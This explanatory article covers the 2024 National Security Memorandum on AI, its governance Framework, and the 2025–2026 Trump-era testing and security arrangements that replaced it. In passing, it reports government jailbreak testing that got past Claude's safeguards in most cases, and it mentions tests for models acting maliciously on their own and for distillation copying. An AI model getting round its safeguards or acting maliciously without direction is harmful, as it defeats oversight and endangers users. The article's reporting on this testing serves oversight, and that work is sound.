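# The Biden National Security Memorandum on AI and Its Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

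## Why the memorandum was written and what it ordered

President Joe Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), a directive on artificial intelligence, on 24 October 2024. Biden's officials presented it as the first National Security Memorandum on AI. In it, Biden told the defense, intelligence and foreign-policy agencies how to support the American AI industry, adopt AI in their own work and deal with other governments on AI. The White House published a companion document the same day, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security (the Framework), with rules for the agencies' own use of AI. President Donald Trump replaced NSM-25 on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

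### Legal force

A national security memorandum is a written order from the president to the executive branch. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that such a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, whatever its title, and stays in force under a new president until that president acts on the matter. NSM-25 therefore remained in force after Biden's term without renewal, and any later president could withdraw it with a signature.

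The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is addressed to a long list of public officials, from the vice president to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. When Biden wanted something from AI developers, such as a chance to test a model before its release, he told an agency to ask for it. Under section 8, the memorandum gives nobody a right to sue the government over it, and agencies carry out its orders only as far as existing law and congressional funding allow.

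The memorandum imposed no duty on companies. On a press call the evening before publication, a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to turn the companies' voluntary safety commitments into law (White House, *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach*, 2024). A senior official replied that talks with Congress were continuing and that the memorandum was about commitments the government could make for itself. Shehu, Kirkpatrick and Singh, three scholars at George Mason University, doubted that this would be enough. In *Four Takeaways from the US National Security Memorandum and Framework* (2024), they expected uneven participation because firms would weigh the benefits of cooperating against pressure from competitors.

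### The gap in the civilian rules

The memorandum originated in Executive Order 14110, the general AI order that the White House issued on 30 October 2023. Section 4.8 gave the National Security Adviser and the deputy chief of staff for policy 270 days to submit a proposed memorandum to the president. It had to guide the security agencies in adopting AI, with specific risk-management practices for uses that might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to address adversaries' use of AI against the United States and its allies. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the National Security Council had delivered the draft in line with the deadline of 26 July 2024. Biden signed the final version three months later.

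A separate document was necessary because the AI rules for civilian agencies did not apply to national security systems, which are government computer systems for intelligence, military or classified work. The White House Office of Management and Budget issued those rules in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, a memorandum usually known by its number, M-24-10. M-24-10 required every agency to appoint a Chief AI Officer within 60 days and to follow minimum practices when it used AI in ways that affect the public's rights or safety.

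Public commenters on the draft had objected to this exemption. Some thought the legal definition of a national security system was so broad that an agency could exempt a law-enforcement or immigration tool by citing a trivial security purpose. Others asked what would happen to systems that civilian and intelligence agencies share. The Office of Management and Budget replied in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024) that it had no choice. Section 10.1(i) of Executive Order 14110 reserved these systems for the coming memorandum, and one of the statutes behind M-24-10 gave the office no power over the intelligence agencies.

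The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) partly closed the gap by placing every federal use of AI under either M-24-10 and its successors or the Framework itself, apart from a few exclusions such as basic research. But which rules applied still depended on the definition of a national security system, which the commenters had called too broad. An agency that classed a tool as such a system still moved it out of the civilian rules.

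### The argument for acting

Section 1 of NSM-25 opens by contrasting AI with radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion, which American security agencies pioneered. The AI breakthrough came mostly outside government and depended on computing power and expertise that private companies hold. The memorandum says that nobody can predict technology with certainty, but that there is little sign that the sources of recent progress are running out: better algorithms, more efficient chips, rising investment and larger training datasets. It says the government risks losing ground to strategic competitors, which it does not name, if it does not put AI to use "with responsible speed". *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, an early analysis by Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes China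 as by far the most formidable competitor.

The same section warns that misuse of AI could help authoritarian governments and lead to human rights abuses, and that systems without protections could cause harm even without malicious intent. Several experts annotated the memorandum in *Noteworthy* (2024), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank. One of them, Paul Scharre, considered the admission about harm without malice significant because so much of the memorandum was about the danger of moving too slowly.

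Jake Sullivan, Biden's National Security Adviser, made the public case for the memorandum on the day of its release in *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security* (2024), a speech at the National Defense University in Washington. He thought AI differed from earlier technologies in its speed, the uncertainty about its course and the leading role of private firms. He used protein folding as an example of the speed. By 2018 scientists had worked out the structures of about 150,000 proteins, sometimes after years of laboratory work, and four years later Google DeepMind had released predicted structures for hundreds of millions. He said the experts he had met disagreed about AI's future course, and that policy had to be ready for both possibilities they described: exponential growth within the decade, or a plateau in which applying existing systems would matter most.

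Sullivan worried most that a country with better models could still fall behind a rival that put its own into use sooner. He compared such a country to a strong team that loses because it never takes the field. Scharre wrote that if the best American laboratories were only 18 to 24 months ahead of the Chinese, and the Pentagon was five to ten years behind the private sector in adopting AI, the national lead "doesn't amount to much".

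The memorandum sought faster adoption of AI but also imposed rules on its use. Sullivan argued that the rules would save time because people who doubt that a system is safe hesitate to try it, and he recalled that safety standards had let early railroads run faster trains. CSIS added that civil servants fear for their careers if they might be breaking a regulation they have never heard of, and that a clear list of banned uses and approval steps removes that fear. The argument is plausible, but Sullivan supported it with an analogy and offered no evidence from the agencies. The Framework also allowed an agency's Chief AI Officer to waive a safeguard that would be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", evidently because some of the rules were expected to slow work down.

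### Three objectives and three documents

Section 2 of the memorandum sets three objectives. The United States was to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, harness powerful AI for national security with appropriate safeguards, and work with allies and partners to foster a stable international framework for governing AI. Sections 3, 4 and 5 address these objectives in order, covering the domestic industry, the government's own use of AI, and diplomacy.

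Most of the memorandum's text is public. According to officials on the press call, a classified annex deals mainly with threats from adversaries. Section 4.2 of NSM-25 sets the minimum contents of the third piece, the Framework, which include a list of prohibited uses and safeguards for "high-impact" uses. The section also makes the Framework the security counterpart of M-24-10.

The two public documents differ in scope and in how officials can change them. As CSIS pointed out, NSM-25 is mostly about frontier AI models, the general-purpose systems near the cutting edge of performance, while the Framework covers all AI, including tools from the previous decade such as face recognition. The National Security Council's Deputies Committee, made up of the second-ranking officials of the security departments, could revise the Framework without a new presidential memorandum. Each department then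 had to write its own matching guidance and review it every year.

### The orders

The best-known orders made the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute (AISI) the government's main contact for voluntary model testing and required the intelligence agencies to help protect AI companies from foreign spies. Many other orders concerned the people, machines and contracts that AI depends on.

Biden declared it a national security priority to let highly skilled foreign AI workers enter and work in the United States. The Departments of State, Defense and Homeland Security were to use "all available legal authorities" to bring them in quickly, after vetting. The National Security Adviser had to meet with the agencies to look for ways to speed up visas for people who work with sensitive technologies, including narrower criteria for the extra security checks that delay some applications. Two White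 House economic offices were to study the market for AI talent and the competitive position of American AI firms. The security agencies also had to revise their hiring practices and speed up security clearances where appropriate.

The memorandum required the Defense and Energy Departments and the intelligence agencies to consider the needs of large-scale AI whenever they planned or renovated a computing facility. It directed the White House chief of staff to coordinate efforts to speed up permits for data centers, power plants, transmission lines and fiber links. Sullivan spoke of adding "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of clean power within a few years; CSIS put total U.S. generating capacity at 1,250 gigawatts. Allen and Goldston read "coordinate" as an implicit acknowledgment that much of the power over budgets and permits belongs to Congress, the states and local governments. Vivek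 Chilukuri similarly wrote for CNAS that research funding and immigration reform usually need legislation.

The National AI Research Resource, a smaller pilot program that Biden had ordered in Executive Order 14110, gives universities, nonprofits and independent researchers computing power and data they could not otherwise obtain. NSM-25 told the National Science Foundation to keep using it for that purpose. *Biden-Harris Administration Outlines Coordinated Approach to Harness Power of AI* (2024), the White House fact sheet on the memorandum, explains that AI was too complex to leave to "a small cohort of large firms".

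Procurement reform started with a working group under the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The group had 210 days to recommend rule changes to the council that writes the federal purchasing rules. The aims were faster buying, objective measures of safety, shared use of AI across agencies and simpler procedures, so that companies without experienced contracting teams could compete. The council only had to "consider" amending the rules. CSIS credited the White House with identifying the right obstacles in hiring and contracting, but noted that officials had known about them for years and had struggled to remove them.

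The memorandum gave the Defense Department 150 days to evaluate whether the United States could develop and share AI systems with selected allies, and to propose countries and joint projects. It told the State Department to write a strategy for promoting international norms on AI. The strategy had to cover competitors as well as allies, use bodies such as the United Nations and the Group of 7, and stay as close as possible to American domestic rules, including M-24-10.

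The memorandum required the chief AI officers of eleven agencies, including the Defense Department, the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), to form an AI National Security Coordination Group, chaired jointly by the officers from the Defense Department and ODNI. The memorandum predicted that general-purpose models would take over tasks for which each agency had kept its own specialized tools. The group was therefore to look for common ways to buy, test and approve AI, and to report every year for at least five years on how well the agencies' systems worked together.

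### The timetable

Almost every one-off task had a deadline, counted from 24 October 2024. The table lists the main deadlines; the 60-day tasks come from the Framework.

| Days | Due date | Main tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 23 November 2024 | Defense Department and ODNI set up the procurement working group |
| 45 | 8 December 2024 | Chief AI officers form the Coordination Group |
| 60 | 23 December 2024 | Agencies without a Chief AI Officer or an AI Governance Board establish them |
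| 90 | 22 January 2025 | National Security Adviser convenes agencies on visas; Coordination Group creates a talent committee |
| 120 | 21 February 2025 | State Department finishes the norms strategy; NSA develops classified testing for cyber threats |
| 180 | 22 April 2025 | AISI pursues tests of at least two frontier AI models; departments issue their own AI guidance; Framework safeguards for high-impact AI take effect |
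| 270 | 21 July 2025 | Seven agencies and missions report to the president on all their tasks |
| 540 | 17 April 2026 | White House offices develop guidance on computer-based biological and chemical research |

Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 88 days after the memorandum was issued, so Biden's officials had to meet only the first three of these deadlines, which mostly concerned committees and appointments. Every task with a deadline of 90 days or more fell due under Trump, including the model tests, the safeguards and the reports that would have shown the president what the agencies had done.

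Chilukuri wrote that calling for integrated reform in a memorandum is easier than carrying it out in agencies that resist change, and that success would depend on whether the next administration took it up. Allen and Goldston, writing before the November election, expected Kamala Harris to continue most of Biden's AI policy. They noted that the Republican platform promised to repeal Executive Order 14110, the source of the memorandum. But Trump had said in September that he wanted to double the country's electric capacity quickly to compete with China on AI, and they thought he might cancel particular provisions of NSM-25 and keep the rest.

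## Model testing and the protection of AI laboratories from spies

NSM-25 dealt directly with AI companies in section 3.3, on testing their models, and section 3.2, on protecting them from foreign spies. Trump's officials, who inherited most of this work, kept testing voluntary but in June 2026 gave the NSA a central role in it.

### Who tested what

AISI, an office inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was to be companies' main contact for voluntary testing before and after a model's release. The White House divided the tests among agencies by type of risk and by whether testers would need classified information.

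| Agency | Risks | Classified? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, autonomous behavior; where appropriate, privacy, discrimination and free expression | No |
| NSA, through its AI Security Center | Offensive cyber operations | Yes |
| Energy Department, mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration | Nuclear and radiological threats | Both |
| Energy Department, Homeland Security and AISI | Biological and chemical threats | Yes, after a planning stage |

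To check the accuracy of a model's advice on a nuclear device, testers have to compare it with weapons data that are secret by law and held by the Energy Department. The department was to finish a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at the right classification level. Its testers had to examine the model as supplied and, where appropriate, after fine-tuning, which is further training that can bring out abilities the original version does not show. The agencies had 210 days to write a plan for classified tests for biological and chemical threats, including safeguards to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for weapons development.

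The memorandum gave AISI 180 days to pursue tests of at least two frontier models before their release, "subject to private sector cooperation". The tests had to cover whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, behave maliciously without human direction, or automate the building of other models that could do these things. In the same period, AISI had to issue guidance for developers on measuring and reducing such risks. It also had to develop or recommend benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, for science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning.

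If AISI or another agency concluded that someone could use a model to significantly harm public safety, AISI was to tell the developer and recommend ways to reduce the risk, but it could not delay the model's release. At least once a year, AISI had to report to the president on what the tests had found, whether the developers' fixes had worked and whether the testing methods were good enough.

An agency considering a model for security work had to do its own evaluation under the Framework, and it could do so before the model's public release. AISI did not judge whether the agency should use the model, and it had no say in what the government bought. All agencies that ran or paid for safety tests had to send AISI the results within 30 days, as far as secrecy rules allowed, so AISI would have seen more of the government's findings than any other office.

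### What AISI completed

AISI had begun arranging to test models before Biden signed the memorandum. On 29 August 2024, NIST announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave AISI access to their major new models before and after release. AISI then tested one model from each company jointly with the UK AI Safety Institute.

NIST published test results for Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and for OpenAI's o1 in December. The tests covered both models' abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development. o1 solved 45 percent of a set of 40 public hacking challenges, compared with 35 percent for the best comparison model. AISI also used publicly known tricks to try to get past Claude's built-in safeguards, and succeeded in most cases.

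These tests roughly match the memorandum's order to examine two models within 180 days. But Anthropic had released the upgraded Claude on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed NSM-25, so only the o1 test could have been a response to the order. The memorandum mostly gave presidential backing to work that AISI and the two companies had already agreed on.

The guidance for developers got as far as a second draft. NIST published the first draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a revised one on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. The comment period ran into March. AISI's first yearly report was due in July 2025. NSM-25 required AISI to send it to the president and other agencies but did not provide for a public version, so outsiders could not use it to check how much testing had continued.

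### From AISI to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was renaming AISI the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and giving it a new mission (*Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025). According to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, the center was to remain industry's main contact for testing, help companies develop voluntary standards and make voluntary agreements with developers.

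The center kept the tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but its list no longer included tests for discrimination, privacy and free expression. Commerce also assigned it to assess foreign AI systems and oppose foreign regulation that the department considered burdensome for American firms. Lutnick could rename the office, but only a president could withdraw the assignments in NSM-25, and Trump left them in place for another year.

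### The order of 2 June 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities. This started the process that led to a new executive order, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but rejected the draft hours beforehand, reportedly because his former AI adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. According to a comparison by the lobbying firm BGR (2026), the version Trump signed on 2 June cut the government review period from 90 days to 30 and added the Commerce Department to the agencies that the lead officials must consult.

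The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Executive Order 14409, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up a classified benchmarking process that measures how well models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

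The other was a voluntary framework for developers. Under it a company can:

- ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners; and
- work with the government to choose the partners that get early access, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses.

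Section 3(c) adds that nothing in this part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or approval for new models.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order the administration's first direct engagement with testing before release. However, CAISI had been making voluntary agreements for such testing since 2025, so the new elements were the NSA's role and the review period. The order covers much less than NSM-25, since it concerns only cyber abilities and does not provide for biological, chemical or nuclear tests. NIST, which had led the unclassified work under Biden, has only a consulting role.

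Three days later NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25, including the entire division of testing duties in section 3.3. The center still kept its role as a matter of department policy. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's web page under its latest name, still describes it as industry's primary contact for testing. A developer with a new model can therefore work with the center on general testing and with the NSA and its partners on cyber abilities.

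### Testing in late 2026

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on it three days later, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Semafor noted that companies outside the briefings would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen. The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed basic questions that outsiders could not answer, including which models it covers.

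The center has lost much of its visibility. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over as acting director. After Trump ordered agencies on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

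*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, found in November that the center had a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, and had stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress had started asking why. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Critics feared officials might soften findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money.

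Some work has continued in public. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark for judging the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described it as the first benchmark from the company's partnership with the center. The House Science Committee advanced a bill in June to write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Without such a law, a commerce secretary can rename or redirect the center at will, as Lutnick did in 2025.

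### Spies and stolen model weights

Section 3.2 of NSM-25 stated that foreign states "almost certainly" wanted to take American AI advances for their own use. It listed their past methods as research partnerships, investments, insiders and hacking. It also introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for information that would make it substantially cheaper for someone other than the developer to recreate, obtain or use a model's capabilities.

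The main example of a critical technical artifact is a model's weights, the numbers that a company sets through training and that determine how the model responds. A foreign intelligence service that copied the weights would avoid the main expense, which is training, and would need only enough computers to run the model. Under some circumstances, the training data and code also qualify.

Biden gave three orders that might have helped a company in this position. The staff of the National Security Council and ODNI had 90 days to review the documents that set intelligence collection priorities and recommend changes that would help agencies spot threats to AI developers and chipmakers. If an agency then learned of a plan to steal a company's weights, the government would be better able to warn the company.

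ODNI also had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The agencies then had to keep reducing those risks.

A foreign government might also try to get a model's weights by investing in the company that built it. NSM-25 therefore told the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency body that reviews foreign investments for security risks, to consider whether a deal would give a foreign actor access to critical technical artifacts or to secrets about training methods and hardware. This order had the most force behind it because CFIUS can impose conditions on a deal and the president can block one. But the committee only had to consider this "as appropriate", and its reviews do not cover theft by hackers or bribed employees.

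None of these orders set rules for how companies should protect their model weights. Section 3.2 had no requirements for storing them, limiting access to them or reporting a theft. It promised government assistance "as necessary", and section 3.3 added that agencies should publish advice on known AI security weaknesses where appropriate. Biden was stricter with the government's own systems, and gave the director of the NSA 150 days to issue minimum cybersecurity guidance for AI in national security systems. Agencies had to follow that guidance, but a laboratory that sold nothing to the security agencies could ignore it.

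### Partnerships under NSPM-11

Trump kept the voluntary approach and made the offer of help more specific. Under section 4(c) of NSPM-11, the White House gave the Defense and Energy Departments, the director of national intelligence and the NSA, acting through its AI Security Center, 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced American AI. The deadline was 3 October 2026. The agencies may share threat intelligence, help vet staff, stage mock attacks with the companies and strengthen data center security. They may also offer the kind of technical support that defense contractors receive.

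Section 4(c) also covers distillation, a threat that NSM-25 never mentioned. In distillation, someone sends a model a large number of questions and trains another model on its answers, producing a cheaper copy of some of its abilities. Securing the weights better does not prevent this, because they never leave the company's computers. The attacker may look like an ordinary customer, so the company has to recognize suspicious patterns in how people use its service. Intelligence about who is behind the accounts could make that easier. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* presented the provision as a defense against China, although the memorandum names no country.

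The new arrangement deals with companies more directly than the old one, which mostly gave orders to intelligence officials and CFIUS. NSPM-11 orders a strategy with baseline security practices for the security agencies, but section 4(c), like the old arrangement, sets no minimum for the laboratories, and a company can decline the NSA's help.

### How voluntary the arrangements are

The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the June order makes the administration's case for voluntary cooperation by contrasting "hand-in-hand" work with industry and Biden's "top-down regulatory approach". The contrast does not fit NSM-25, whose testing was also voluntary. Both presidents had a practical reason to rely on cooperation, since neither could impose a general testing requirement on private companies by memorandum without a law behind it. Cooperation also gives the government access to unreleased models and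 the engineers who understand them, which a company ordered to comply might provide only grudgingly.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, pointed out that industries often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, so the schemes can matter even without penalties. The 2024 agreements support this view, as does OpenAI's 2026 request that policymakers give the center more money and support. But both examples come from leading firms that were already cooperating. They are weak evidence of how a developer would act if it wanted to release a risky model quickly or hide weak security, and NSM-25 gave the government no way to respond if such a company refused to take part.

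On 12 June, soon after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, quoted OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The government cleared the model for a broad launch in early July. By November Anthropic was offering a newer Fable model to the general public.

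The Center for American Progress concluded that the framework was "voluntary" in name only, since a company that had watched Anthropic lose access to the market would hardly refuse a request. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, had reached much the same view in June in *What Should Be Done* (2026). The evidence consists of two cases from before the framework was finished. Still, they show that the government can make refusal costly by using powers that the June order does not mention. OpenAI's own statements also show that it changed its launch because officials asked.

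The original objection, that companies could decline, carries less weight for testing than it did in 2024. The greater problem is that no public rule sets out when the government will step in or how a company can challenge the decision. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the classified benchmark would be a sound basis for a mandatory system if the administration had not ruled one out.

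Trump has continued to rely on promises. In September he asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a new voluntary safety pact, and ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor them. The original objection still applies in full to security against spies, because the June interventions concerned who could use a model. Neither the controls on Anthropic nor the limits on OpenAI's launch required a laboratory to guard its weights better.

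## What the Framework banned and what it allowed with safeguards

NSM-25 left the rules for agencies' own use of AI to the Framework, which had four "pillars": restrictions on use, minimum practices for managing risk, a catalog of risky uses, and staff training and accountability. The rules applied until June 2026, when the Trump White House rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance".

### Scope

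The Framework applied to AI that a covered agency used as a component of a national security system. The covered agencies were the intelligence agencies, plus any other agency when it used AI in such a system. NSM-25's definition of a covered agency excluded the Executive Office of the President, which includes the National Security Council staff. The rules applied to both existing and new tools, including those that contractors built or ran for the government. If a large database had one AI search function, the rules applied only to that function.

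Six activities fell outside the rules:

- making policy on how people outside the agency use AI;
- examining an AI product because its provider is a target of law enforcement or a national security action;
- developing tests and standards for general use;
- basic and applied research, unless it aims at a particular application for the agency;
- evaluating a product only to decide whether to buy it; and
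- running the controlled tests that the Framework itself required.

Most of these concerned AI that an agency had not yet put into use. An agency did not need a risk assessment to try out a face-recognition product before buying it, but it had to complete one before using the product on real cases.

### The nine prohibitions

The Framework prohibited agencies from using AI in any way that violates domestic or international law. It also barred them from using AI "with the intent or purpose to" do any of nine things.

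| Prohibited use of AI | Limits on the ban |
|---|---|
| Profile, target or track people for exercising legal rights such as free speech | Applied only if this was the sole basis |
| Suppress or burden free speech or the right to a lawyer | Applied only if unlawful |
| Disadvantage people because of ethnicity, national origin, race, sex, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability or religion | Applied only if unlawful |
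| Detect or infer a person's emotional state | Exception for "a lawful and justified reason", such as the health of consenting government staff |
| Infer religion, ethnicity, race, sexual orientation, disability, gender identity or politics from biometric data, such as images of faces | Applied only if the AI relied on biometrics alone |
| Estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike | Allowed with rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff |
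| Make the final decision on a person's immigration status, asylum or entry | AI could still influence the decision |
| Issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output | Allowed with a sufficient warning to readers |
| Remove the human from steps critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons | None |

The two bans limited by the word "unlawfully" added no new restriction, because the conduct was already illegal. The phrase "intent or purpose" also narrowed the whole list. If flawed training data caused a watchlist tool to flag too many people of one religion, and nobody had intended that, the agency had not broken the ban, but it had to address the problem through the bias checks for high-impact AI.

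Civil liberties lawyers focused on the word "solely". In Just Security's collection of expert comments, *The U.S. National Security Memorandum on AI*, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) both pointed out that an agency can usually find another reason for targeting a person. Toomey added that the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI had long gotten around similar restrictions in this way. Under the Framework's wording, an agency that tracked an activist because of her speeches and one trip abroad could argue that the ban did not apply.

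The rule on casualty estimates in effect allows AI to produce them under two conditions, neither of which was new to the military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) reproduces the AI principles that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020. These already called for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and for testing within a system's defined uses throughout its life. The Framework turned these general principles into specific requirements for casualty estimates.

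In immigration cases, AI could not make the final determination, but it could score an asylum claim and recommend refusal, a use that counted as high-impact. An officer who approved every recommendation within a minute would arguably have satisfied the ban. The only protection against this was a requirement that agencies guard against excessive trust in high-impact AI. Similarly, an agency could publish an intelligence analysis produced by AI alone if it warned readers and treated the AI as high-impact.

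The nuclear rule was the firmest of the nine. It covered both the information that reaches the president and the execution of an order. It allowed some use of AI in early warning and planning as long as a human remained in the critical steps, but the Framework did not define "critical". According to *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* (Liang, 2024), Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, renewed their commitment to the same principle at a meeting in Lima on 16 November.

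The list of banned uses was much shorter than civil liberties groups had wanted. In a July 2024 letter published by the Brennan Center (2024), 12 organizations asked the White House to ban or heavily restrict the use of AI for mass surveillance, selecting strike targets, emotion recognition, risk scoring, predictive policing, social media monitoring and immigration enforcement. Of these, only emotion recognition got its own ban, with an exception. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden official who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, was still encouraged that the security agencies had a list of banned uses at all.

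### High-impact AI

An AI use that no ban covered could still be high-impact. This meant that its output served as a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, democratic values, rights, privacy or safety. Agencies had to check every existing and planned use against this definition. The Framework presumed that a use was high-impact if AI controlled or significantly influenced the outcome of any of these activities:

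- tracking or identifying people in real time by biometrics alone, for military or law enforcement action;
- classing someone as a terrorist, insider threat or other security threat, where this could affect the person's safety, liberty, job, immigration status or constitutional rights;
- determining immigration status, asylum or entry;
- the sensitive uses listed in M-24-10, if they took place in the United States, affected U.S. persons or had a bearing on immigration;
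- designing, testing or managing sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that could unintentionally become usable as weapons;
- operating malicious software in which AI rewrites code without human oversight and might malfunction, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure; and
- producing finished intelligence analysis by AI alone.

Patel gave face recognition and social media monitoring as examples of the uses carried over from M-24-10. Because of the geographic limit, an agency that monitored the posts of foreigners abroad did not face the presumption. It only had to apply the general definition, which is harder to meet because it requires "a principal basis" rather than significant influence. An agency that described its tool as one input among many could reasonably argue that the safeguards did not apply.

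Department heads could add categories to the lists of banned and high-impact uses, but the Framework gave them no power to remove any. They had to publish what they added, apart from classified annexes.

The Framework put AI that affected the government's own workers in a separate category with a lower threshold. This category covered AI whose output was "a significant basis" for a decision with serious consequences for a service member, a civilian employee or someone with a job offer. Such decisions included hiring, pay, promotion, dismissal, performance reviews and medical diagnoses. Besides following all the practices for high-impact AI, agencies had to consult the workforce and seek consent "as appropriate", notify people when AI had informed a decision against them, and offer a human review where practicable. Travelers placed on a watchlist with the help of AI had no comparable right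 to notice.

### Autonomous weapons

The Framework left AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. In June 2026, Trump ordered the department to update the directive. The January 2023 version, in force when Biden signed NSM-25, does not ban autonomous weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military fields it.

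Systems that need no such approval include semi-autonomous weapons and human-supervised systems that strike equipment to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, so the Framework's rule on self-rewriting malicious software covered an area that the directive did not.

On the press call before publication, a reporter asked about Maven, a Pentagon system already helping American forces choose targets in the Middle East. According to the White House transcript, officials pointed to the Framework, Directive 3000.09 and an international declaration on military AI. But the directive covers only weapon systems, and the Framework's list of presumed high-impact uses did not mention software that suggests buildings or vehicles as targets for a person to approve. Such software probably met the Framework's general definition of high-impact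 uses, since a mistaken strike can kill people, but the Pentagon itself would have decided whether it did.

### The minimum practices

Agencies had 180 days to start following the minimum practices for high-impact AI, including tools already in use. The first step was a risk and impact assessment. The agency had to state the AI's purpose, support the expected benefit with figures or other analysis, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It also had to document how the system might fail and how the agency would reduce the risks. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not to use the AI.

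The assessment also had to cover data quality. Officials needed to know where the data came from, whether they were relevant to the task and reflected the range of cases the system would meet, and how the agency would measure and limit errors. Companies that sell AI models often do not share their training data, and in those cases the agency had to obtain a sufficient description of the data from the company.

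Next, the agency had to test the system in a realistic setting. The White House encouraged small trials with close monitoring before a wider release. Then, "to the extent practicable", a reviewer who had not directly helped develop the system had to evaluate it for its planned use and give the results to the agency's AI Governance Board, a committee of senior officials. The agency also had to check whether the system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups, and reduce anything that might cause unlawful discrimination or harmful bias.

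Operators needed training in the AI system's limits and likely failures. The agency had to counter automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough thought. It also had to make specific people accountable for decisions that relied on AI. Once the system was in use, staff had to monitor and test it regularly and review it periodically as circumstances changed. Staff also needed a way to report unsafe or prohibited uses.

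The practices covered most of the ways such a system might go wrong, but set no numerical limits, such as a maximum error rate. Each agency decided how much testing and human oversight was enough.

### Waivers and inventories

An agency's Chief AI Officer could waive one or more of the minimum practices for a specific AI application. After consulting the agency's civil liberties and privacy officers or other relevant officials, the officer had to explain in writing why following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or cause exceptionally grave damage to national security. Liang noted that waivers were not available for prohibited uses.

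A waiver lasted at most one year, but the Framework set no limit on how many times the officer could renew it. The officer could not delegate the power to grant waivers. After granting or revoking one, the officer had to inform the agency's leadership immediately and, within three days, send the department head and the National Security Adviser the scope, reasons and evidence. The officer also had to review all waivers every year and reassess a waiver if the system or its use changed significantly.

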